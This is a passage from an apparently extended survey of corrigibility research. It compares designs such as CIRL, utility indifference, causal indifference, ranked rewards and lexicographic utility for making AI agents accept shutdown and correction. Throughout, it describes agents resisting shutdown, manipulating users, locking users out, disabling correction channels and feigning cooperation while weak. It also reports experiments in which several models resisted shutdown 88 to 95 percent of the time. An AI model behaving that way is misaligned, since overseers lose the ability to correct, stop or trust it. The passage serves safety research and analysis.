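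Richard Ngo, another participant, doubts that the good behaviour has anything to do with values. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, also scouts for information and plays cautiously until it has it, but it is learning how to win. Shah agrees that uncertainty about reward is mathematically equivalent to uncertainty about a fact concerning the human, and claims only that some version of CIRL, with the correct human model, would behave as described. That is enough to show that an agent can ask questions and act cautiously while maximising expected payoff. It doesn't show how to build such an agent, and Shah doesn't claim to know the correct human model.

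Much of the disagreement was about what corrigibility is for. Soares described its purpose as "surviving your civilization's inability to do the job right on the first try". An agent whose prior and human model reliably lead it to the right preferences doesn't need corrigibility, and its designers could let it run. Shah had been thinking of a process by which an agent finds out what is good, and after this exchange he agreed that CIRL doesn't help people survive failures. He had drawn a similar distinction in his comment on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, where he called an agent that correctly maximises expected utility but prevents its own shutdown "aligned but not corrigible".

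Soares accepts that having the agent work out what people want is part of the solution. He objects only to presenting it as a reason to stop worrying about corrigibility. He wants a corrigible agent to accept changes to itself even when its updated model predicts that the humans are about to make a big mistake by their own standards. A CIRL agent accepts a correction only if the correction changes its estimate enough. If corrigibility means accepting correction and shutdown without resisting, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that CIRL doesn't provide it, though Shah is right that CIRL provides something useful for a time.

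How long the period of correction lasts depends less on the agent's general intelligence than on what the human knows that the agent doesn't. A doctor knows far more medicine than the patient but still has to ask where it hurts. An agent could surpass every human engineer and still need to ask whether people would mind an orange sky. The period ends sooner if the agent can get that information elsewhere, and it may end even before the agent gets the information if the agent can foresee getting it.

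Designers can't easily tell from an agent's behaviour how long it will go on accepting corrections. Soares lists three reasons a young, weak AI system might accept them: it is corrigible, it is pursuing what is good and finds the corrections informative, or it is pursuing something else and calculates that resistance would get it shut down. The designers see the same cooperation in all three cases while the system is weak.

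## Can deference be made to survive errors in the agent's model?

An agent that defers because the human's answer is informative will stop deferring once its model implies, perhaps wrongly, that the answer adds nothing. The proposed fixes either give the agent another reason to accept shutdown or require less of the model to be correct. Carey and Everitt compare several of them, including CIRL, in a single influence diagram.

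### The shutdown diagram

```
D1 ----> H ----> D2 ----> S ----> U
```

The agent makes a first decision, D1. The human then makes a request, H, where 0 means "shut down" and 1 means "continue". The agent makes a second decision, D2, about whether to obey. S = 0 means that the agent and any other agents it has created have actually shut down, and U is the human's utility. A particular problem can have more nodes and arrows, and D1 may affect anything that comes later. H is a chance node, so the human can follow any rule for making the request.

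The diagram separates the decision to obey from the shutdown itself because either can happen without the other. An agent may decide to obey after handing its work to other agents that keep running. Or someone may cut the agent's power, which shuts it down whatever it decides.

Carey and Everitt define three properties:

| Property | Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$ | Ignoring a request, or being unable to carry it out |
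| Vigilance | If $\mathbb{E}[U \mid o^H] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid o^H]$, then $H=0$ | A human who fails to ask for shutdown when they should |
| Caution | $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$ | An agent that has made itself indispensable |

The "do" in the first row means that someone sets the request to "shut down" from outside, so obedience also covers requests the human would never normally make. In the second row, $o^H$ is what the human has observed, and $U_{S=0}$ is their utility if the agent shuts down. A human who always asks for shutdown counts as vigilant, but one who knows more about the agent's plans can be vigilant with fewer requests.

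Vigilance and obedience alone don't stop an agent from making its own shutdown harmful, so caution is also needed. Suppose an agent takes over a building's electricity supply, so that the human's utility is −10 if the agent is left on and −100 if it is switched off. A vigilant human will leave the agent on, so an obedient agent will have no shutdown instruction to follow.

An agent with all three properties is *shutdown instructable*, and its expected value to the human is at least 0. This is because whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human tells the agent to shut down and an obedient agent complies. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is worth at least 0.

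Shutdown instructability is close to corrigibility but permits some manipulation. An agent could meet the definition while curing cancer and manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as they would still rather have it running. The definition also concerns behaviour, while Soares and colleagues wrote about what an agent attempts or has an incentive to do. Behaviour is easier to test, since nobody has to look inside the agent or assume that it maximises anything. But an agent is instructable only with a particular human, so it may lose the property when someone less attentive takes over.

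### Aligned but obstructive

An agent could also shut down at the right times without listening to the human. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever doing so would be better for the human, given what the human has observed.

Their example is a chatbot whose user is equally likely to enjoy talking to it or not. Suppose continuing the conversation is worth +1 to a user who enjoys it and −1 to one who doesn't, and stopping is worth 0. A chatbot that obeys the user without manipulating them earns 1/2 on average. If manipulated users say the opposite of what they want, a chatbot that manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what they say also earns 1/2 on average. This second chatbot is shutdown aligned because it stops exactly when it should, even though it disobeys every request.

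If this user comes to care only about being obeyed, the manipulative chatbot is worth −1 to them, which is worse than having no chatbot, while the obedient one serves them well. An agent is *non-obstructive* if it remains at least as good for the human as shutting down under a given range of changes in what they want and how they act on it. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that doesn't itself undermine vigilance. To prove one direction, they construct, for any agent that might disobey, a human who would find that disobedience terrible. The theorem doesn't require caution, so an indispensable agent can still be non-obstructive.

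An instructable agent is always shutdown aligned. The reverse holds, in a weaker form that covers only requests that actually occur, under four conditions:

1. The agent doesn't simply shut down every time.
2. Its second decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. Whenever the human asks for shutdown or fails to be vigilant, the agent thinks shutdown might be the better option.
4. The agent is cautious.

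The third condition expresses the idea behind assistance games, that an uncertain agent should listen to the human. It is in tension with Carey and Everitt's earlier result that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned if, among other conditions, its observations reveal the human's preferences with certainty.

An agent that knows the human's preferences exactly can satisfy the uncertainty condition only if every shutdown request is correct. If the human makes a mistaken request, the agent recognises the mistake and has no reason to obey.

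### Paying the agent to accept shutdown

A designer might instead reward the agent for shutting down. Carey tests this on the agent with the sign error. Its designers have hard-coded it to obey, but it can reach its goal by a detour around the button. The agent thinks the risky outcome is equally likely to be worth 2 or 54, so it expects 28 if nobody stops it.

A very large reward for shutdown, say 100, makes the faulty agent shut down. But an agent with the correct reward function then wants to shut down too, and the human gets nothing from either. A subtler approach is *utility indifference*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. The agent receives for shutting down exactly what it would have expected from continuing, so that it has no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. In Carey's simple version, this makes the agent indifferent once it has reached the button. Whether it goes there depends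 on the detour:

| Reward for shutting down | The detour | What the faulty agent does | Can the human expect to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Either way | Shuts down, as does a correct agent | No, the game is worth 0 |
| 28 | Costs 0.1 | Goes to the button and shuts down when told | Yes, 0.9 |
| 28 | Earns 0.1 | Avoids the button | No |

A difference of 0.2 in the agent's payoff determines whether the human can avoid a loss of 50. Carey thinks a small gain from the detour is as realistic as a small loss, since the agent might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources.

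Designers could raise the compensating reward to match the value of the best route that avoids shutdown. The agent would then be indifferent between the routes, and nothing would determine which one it took. They could have it break ties by asking the human, but it would then ask whenever its action could affect the chance of shutdown. Carey thinks this defeats the purpose of giving the agent autonomy, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

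### Planning as if the request were fixed

Carey and Everitt analyse a fuller version of utility indifference. The agent has a normal reward $R^N$ for its task and a shutdown reward $R^S$ that penalises it for running after a request to stop. If the request comes, the agent also receives the compensation

$$f = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0].$$

With this added, the value of its first decision is

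$$P(H{=}1)\,\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1] + P(H{=}0)\big(\mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H{=}0] + f\big) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1].$$

The probability of a request has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by making one more or less likely. In effect, it plans in a different diagram from the one it lives in:

```
What happens:      D1 ----> H ----> D2 ----> S ----> U

What the agent     D1 ------------+--------+
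plans for:                        |        |
                                  v        v
                   h' ----------> D2' ---> S' ---> R'
```

In the second diagram, no arrow leads from the first decision to the request, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the request. But utility indifference fixes h' at "continue", so the agent makes its first decision as if nobody will ever ask it to stop.

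A utility-indifferent agent would sell a receiver that it uses only for shutdown signals if the sale raised its task reward by 0.1. It would also build helpers that can't be switched off if they were slightly cheaper. The guarantee for utility indifference therefore has to assume that the agent can still obey, regardless of its earlier actions. It also assumes that both requests always have some chance of occurring, that shutting down is always harmless, and that the human stays vigilant.

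*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, repairs the first of these weaknesses. The agent plans for both possible requests, but as if someone else set them:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)].$$

If running after a request carries a penalty of 100, selling the receiver now adds 0.1 to the first term and subtracts 100 from the second. The agent therefore keeps the receiver and avoids building helpers that it couldn't shut down. It only needs some way to stay able to obey, and designers don't have to estimate how likely a request is.

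Neither method gives the agent a reason to keep the human well informed. Suppose a persuasive tone makes the agent slightly better at its task but also stops some people from asking it to shut down. An indifferent agent adopts the tone to do the task better, not to prevent requests, and neither method counts the lost requests. In an example by Carey and Everitt, both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the human for a small gain and then faithfully obey a request that no longer reflects what the human wants. The human's average payoff is −1/4, so they would have been better off if the agent had shut down. A CIRL agent with a correct model would at least count this harm, because its payoff is the same as the human's.

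### Making control a constraint

Carey and Everitt propose a more direct method. The agent maximises any reward $R$ its designers choose, but only over policies that are obedient and cautious and keep the human vigilant:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to obedience, vigilance and caution.}$$

If any policy meets the constraints, the result is shutdown instructable by definition. A sign error in $R$ can make the agent useless, but it can't make the agent ignore the human.

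The constraints are difficult to specify. Obedience requires a definition of shutdown, which is easy for a machine with a plug and harder for one that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to others. Vigilance and caution require the human's true utility function, because they depend on when shutdown would be better and whether it does harm. Carey and Everitt point out that this is circular, because designers who had that function could have the agent maximise it, and that an algorithm that takes the function as an input isn't robust to errors in it.

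They suggest approximations. To help the human stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, or the agent could learn to explain the plan's consequences. Interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could detect lies. To promote caution, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects without knowing exactly what people value. These methods may fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1.

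That requirement also limits how useful the agent can be, more so when the human is less reliable. If the human sometimes misses a harmful plan, the agent may choose only policies that contain no harm the human could miss. One such policy is to shut down immediately, provided that shutdown is safe.

### Letting users replace the learner

Deference might also survive an error if people can remove the part of the agent that contains it. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, one agent planned with its current reward function as if no update would change its later behaviour, and it neither avoided the user nor tampered with the function. Everitt and colleagues suggest applying this to the learning process, so that the agent learns the human's preferences from data but plans as if its current way of learning will stay in place.

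Suppose users are about to replace an agent's learning process. By the agent's current estimate, the replacement would reduce its reward by 10, while locking the users out would reduce it by 1. An agent that foresees the effect of the replacement locks them out, but one that plans as if its learning process will stay the same counts only the loss of 1, so it does not lock them out. If the learner causes trouble, users can replace it with one that always outputs the current reward function, then edit that function themselves. In the earlier office example, where the agent's prior excluded a worker who wanted nothing, users could install a learner with a wider prior.

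This hybrid keeps an advantage of assistance games, since the agent can still prepare for several possible preferences and avoid side effects that would be bad under some of them. Everitt and colleagues add that some standard algorithms, such as Q-learning, may naturally ignore future changes in this way.

The guarantee assumes that the learner affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or machines can inspect the learner, the agent may want to change it to influence them, for example to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Users also have to notice the error and replace the learner. Until they do, the agent treats "stop" as evidence and may overrule it.

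An agent that ignores future updates also has no reason to protect the channel through which they arrive. If dismantling the channel earned 0.1, the agent would dismantle it, as in the last of Carey's games. The agent is less useful because it plans on the false assumption that no updates will come. It may spend a week pushing rocks into the goal area and the next week pushing them out again.

### Ranking obedience above the task

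The agents in Nayebi's design don't need to be uncertain about anything in order to wait for the human. They receive five separate rewards, in order of priority:

| Reward | How the agent gains or loses it |
|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off |
| 2. Switch access | Loses as much as it changes the probability that the off switch works |
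| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4. Low impact | Loses when its action changes how well other objectives could be achieved |
| 5. Task | Between $-B$ and $B$, depending on how well the task goes |

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights $\alpha_1 > \dots > \alpha_5$ far enough apart that lower rewards can't outbid higher ones. For waiting to win, for instance, the weights must satisfy

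$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5.$$

Suppose $B$ is 1, an irreversible action incurs the full impact penalty of 1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Acting without approval loses 14 on deference. The most the agent could gain is 8 for truthfulness, 3 for low impact and 2 for the task, or 13 in total. So it waits, however confident it is and however often the human errs. Nayebi proves that in a single round such an agent always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, minimises its impact, and otherwise does its task as well as possible. Learning more about the human doesn't weaken the agent's incentive to wait, so the problem of fully updated deference doesn't arise.

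Designers will have to train some of these rewards, and Nayebi bounds the damage from errors. With the weights above, if the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.01 and the agent plans perfectly, the chance that it acts alone, lies or does something irreversible is at most about 9 percent. Widening the gaps between the weights lowers the bound. But the bound depends on the largest error in any possible situation, and a sign error in the deference reward would be an error of 14. The design therefore needs the agent to have accurate measures of waiting, access, truth and impact, rather than an accurate model of human preferences. This is probably an improvement, since it is easier for a programmer to check whether an agent waited than whether it has the right prior.

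The guarantee for many rounds is narrower than it seems, because it covers only agents that hardly plan ahead. It requires three safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. One of the margins is smaller than $\alpha_4$, which is the smallest of four weights in that sum and so less than a quarter of it. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, which means the agent gives the next round less than a ninth of the weight it gives the current one.

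The design also assumes that the human is competent. Nayebi shows that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, and derives a benefit only by assuming vigilance and caution in Carey and Everitt's sense. The truthfulness reward offers limited help with vigilance, because an agent that stays silent makes no false statements and so receives the full reward.

The drawback is that the agent asks before every action, however trivial. This takes up the human's time and, as in the file-deletion game, can lower the payoff even when asking carries no penalty. The proofs also don't cover an agent that attackers have modified. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

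### When the human can't compare

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* starts from an error in how designers collect evidence. People have incomplete preferences if there are options they can't rank and don't regard as equally good. For example, a person may be unable to rank two suppliers when one is better by 4 on price and worse by 4 on reliability. If forced to choose, they might weight price at 0.6 on Monday and pick the cheaper supplier, then weight it at 0.4 on Tuesday and pick the more reliable one.

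If a person is forced to choose on two different days and the choices conflict, an agent that assumes a single scale of value will treat one of them as a mistake. The paper proves that forced choices of this kind make a fully rational human look error-prone. An agent that is certain of the human's utility never defers to someone who looks error-prone, so designers can remove its reason to defer by the way they ask their questions. The usual training data for chatbots has this flaw, because people must pick one of two answers.

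The repair lets people say that they can't compare the options, and has the agent learn several utility functions at once. The paper proves that no alternative then dominates deferring to a rational human, meaning that none is better by all the human's standards. This restores the original theorem in a slightly weaker form. The repair doesn't help with real mistakes. It also makes the agent slower to act, because the agent defers more often when it has several utility functions to learn instead of one, and does nothing when it can't compare its own options.

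### Shutdown before everything else

The same paper treats shutdown commands separately, in response to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the theorem for an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone less or more likely to press it. Under six assumptions about rational choice, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it to be pressed. If continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0, each percentage point reduction in the chance of shutdown is worth 0.1. A useful agent will often have a preference one way or the other.

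One way to make deference survive these errors is to have the agent's preference depend on the human's command. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that finds something foul on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the agent's utility is the value of its task plus a bonus $\gamma$ (not the discount factor here) for obeying the human's command to be on or off.

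The bonus must be larger than anything the agent could gain by disobeying. With a bonus of 20, the agent shuts down if evading shutdown would let it finish one task worth 10, but stays on if it could finish three. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite one doesn't work either, because the agent could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one when both have infinite value.

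The paper's solution is a lexicographic utility, under which the agent first compares how well its options comply with the shutdown command and considers the task only to break ties. Such a utility is non-Archimedean, meaning that no number of completed tasks can outweigh a loss in compliance. The agent is still useful because its options usually comply equally well, so it usually chooses between them based on the task.

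This works if the agent recognises the command, the human never gives it by mistake, and the surroundings make shutdown safe, as when a qualified pilot can take over from the autopilot. The proof also takes the command as given, so it doesn't cover an agent that influences whether the human gives it. The paper acknowledges a related problem that Thornley raised, in which an agent accepts a loss now so that it can manipulate the button later.

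Strict priority can make an agent useless if the top rule is vague or involves risk. An agent that must never kill anyone can't drive a car to fetch coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. The paper argues that shutdown avoids most of this trouble because the instruction is clear and its consequences are easier to model. It leaves open how to build a utility function with this strict priority into a real system. It also shows why training on ordinary preference data is unlikely to produce one. If the data doesn't record whether the human had asked for shutdown, the agent learns whichever behaviour most examples favour, so it will try to shut down either always or never.

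In Thornley's own proposal, as *The Veto Variable* describes it, the agent itself has incomplete preferences. It has no preference between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time, and it doesn't need to be uncertain about its objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a modification that works with any goal, so the agent doesn't need to be maximising human utility either. By the paper's account, the modification meets four of the five conditions that Soares and colleagues set, with an extension for the condition about creating other agents.

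### What each repair has to get right

The designs can be compared on two of Carey's cases. In one, the task reward has a sign error and the human says "stop". In the other, the agent would gain slightly by removing the button or the channel that carries corrections.

| Design | Human says "stop" | Small gain from removing the button | What must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | Continues | Removes it | The prior, the reward function and the human model |
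| Utility indifference | Shuts down if it still can | Removes it | The compensation, and the human's vigilance |
| Causal indifference | Shuts down | Keeps it | The definition of shutdown, and the human's vigilance |
| Constrained optimisation | Shuts down | Keeps it | The human's true utility, as used in the constraints |
| Replaceable learner | May continue until users replace the learner | Removes it | Users' ability to notice the error in time |
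| Nayebi's ranked rewards | Shuts down | Keeps it | The four safety rewards, and the human's vigilance |
| Lexicographic utility | Shuts down | Not covered | Recognition of the command, and a safe way to shut down |

Most of these designs can make an agent obey a shutdown request without a correct model of what people want, because designers can specify the link from the request to the shutdown. But without such a model or an assumption in its place, none of them can ensure vigilance, which requires the human to know when to make the request. Vigilance depends on what the human understands about the agent's plans and whether those plans are good for them, so it brings back the question of human values that the repairs were meant to avoid.

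Thorstad argues that technical solutions of this kind impose a high "safety tax" on performance, and that designers should find out how often AI systems resist shutdown, and why, before accepting it. In the most thorough experiment he discusses, researchers gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. A team at DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to allow the shutdown, or the reason for it.

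Newer systems have replaced all of these models, and no task in the experiment could have caused serious harm. The results suggest that some apparent resistance was confusion about instructions, which clearer wording can easily fix. They provide little evidence about an agent that understands the instruction perfectly but has calculated, from a wrong model, that the human would be better off if the agent carried on.
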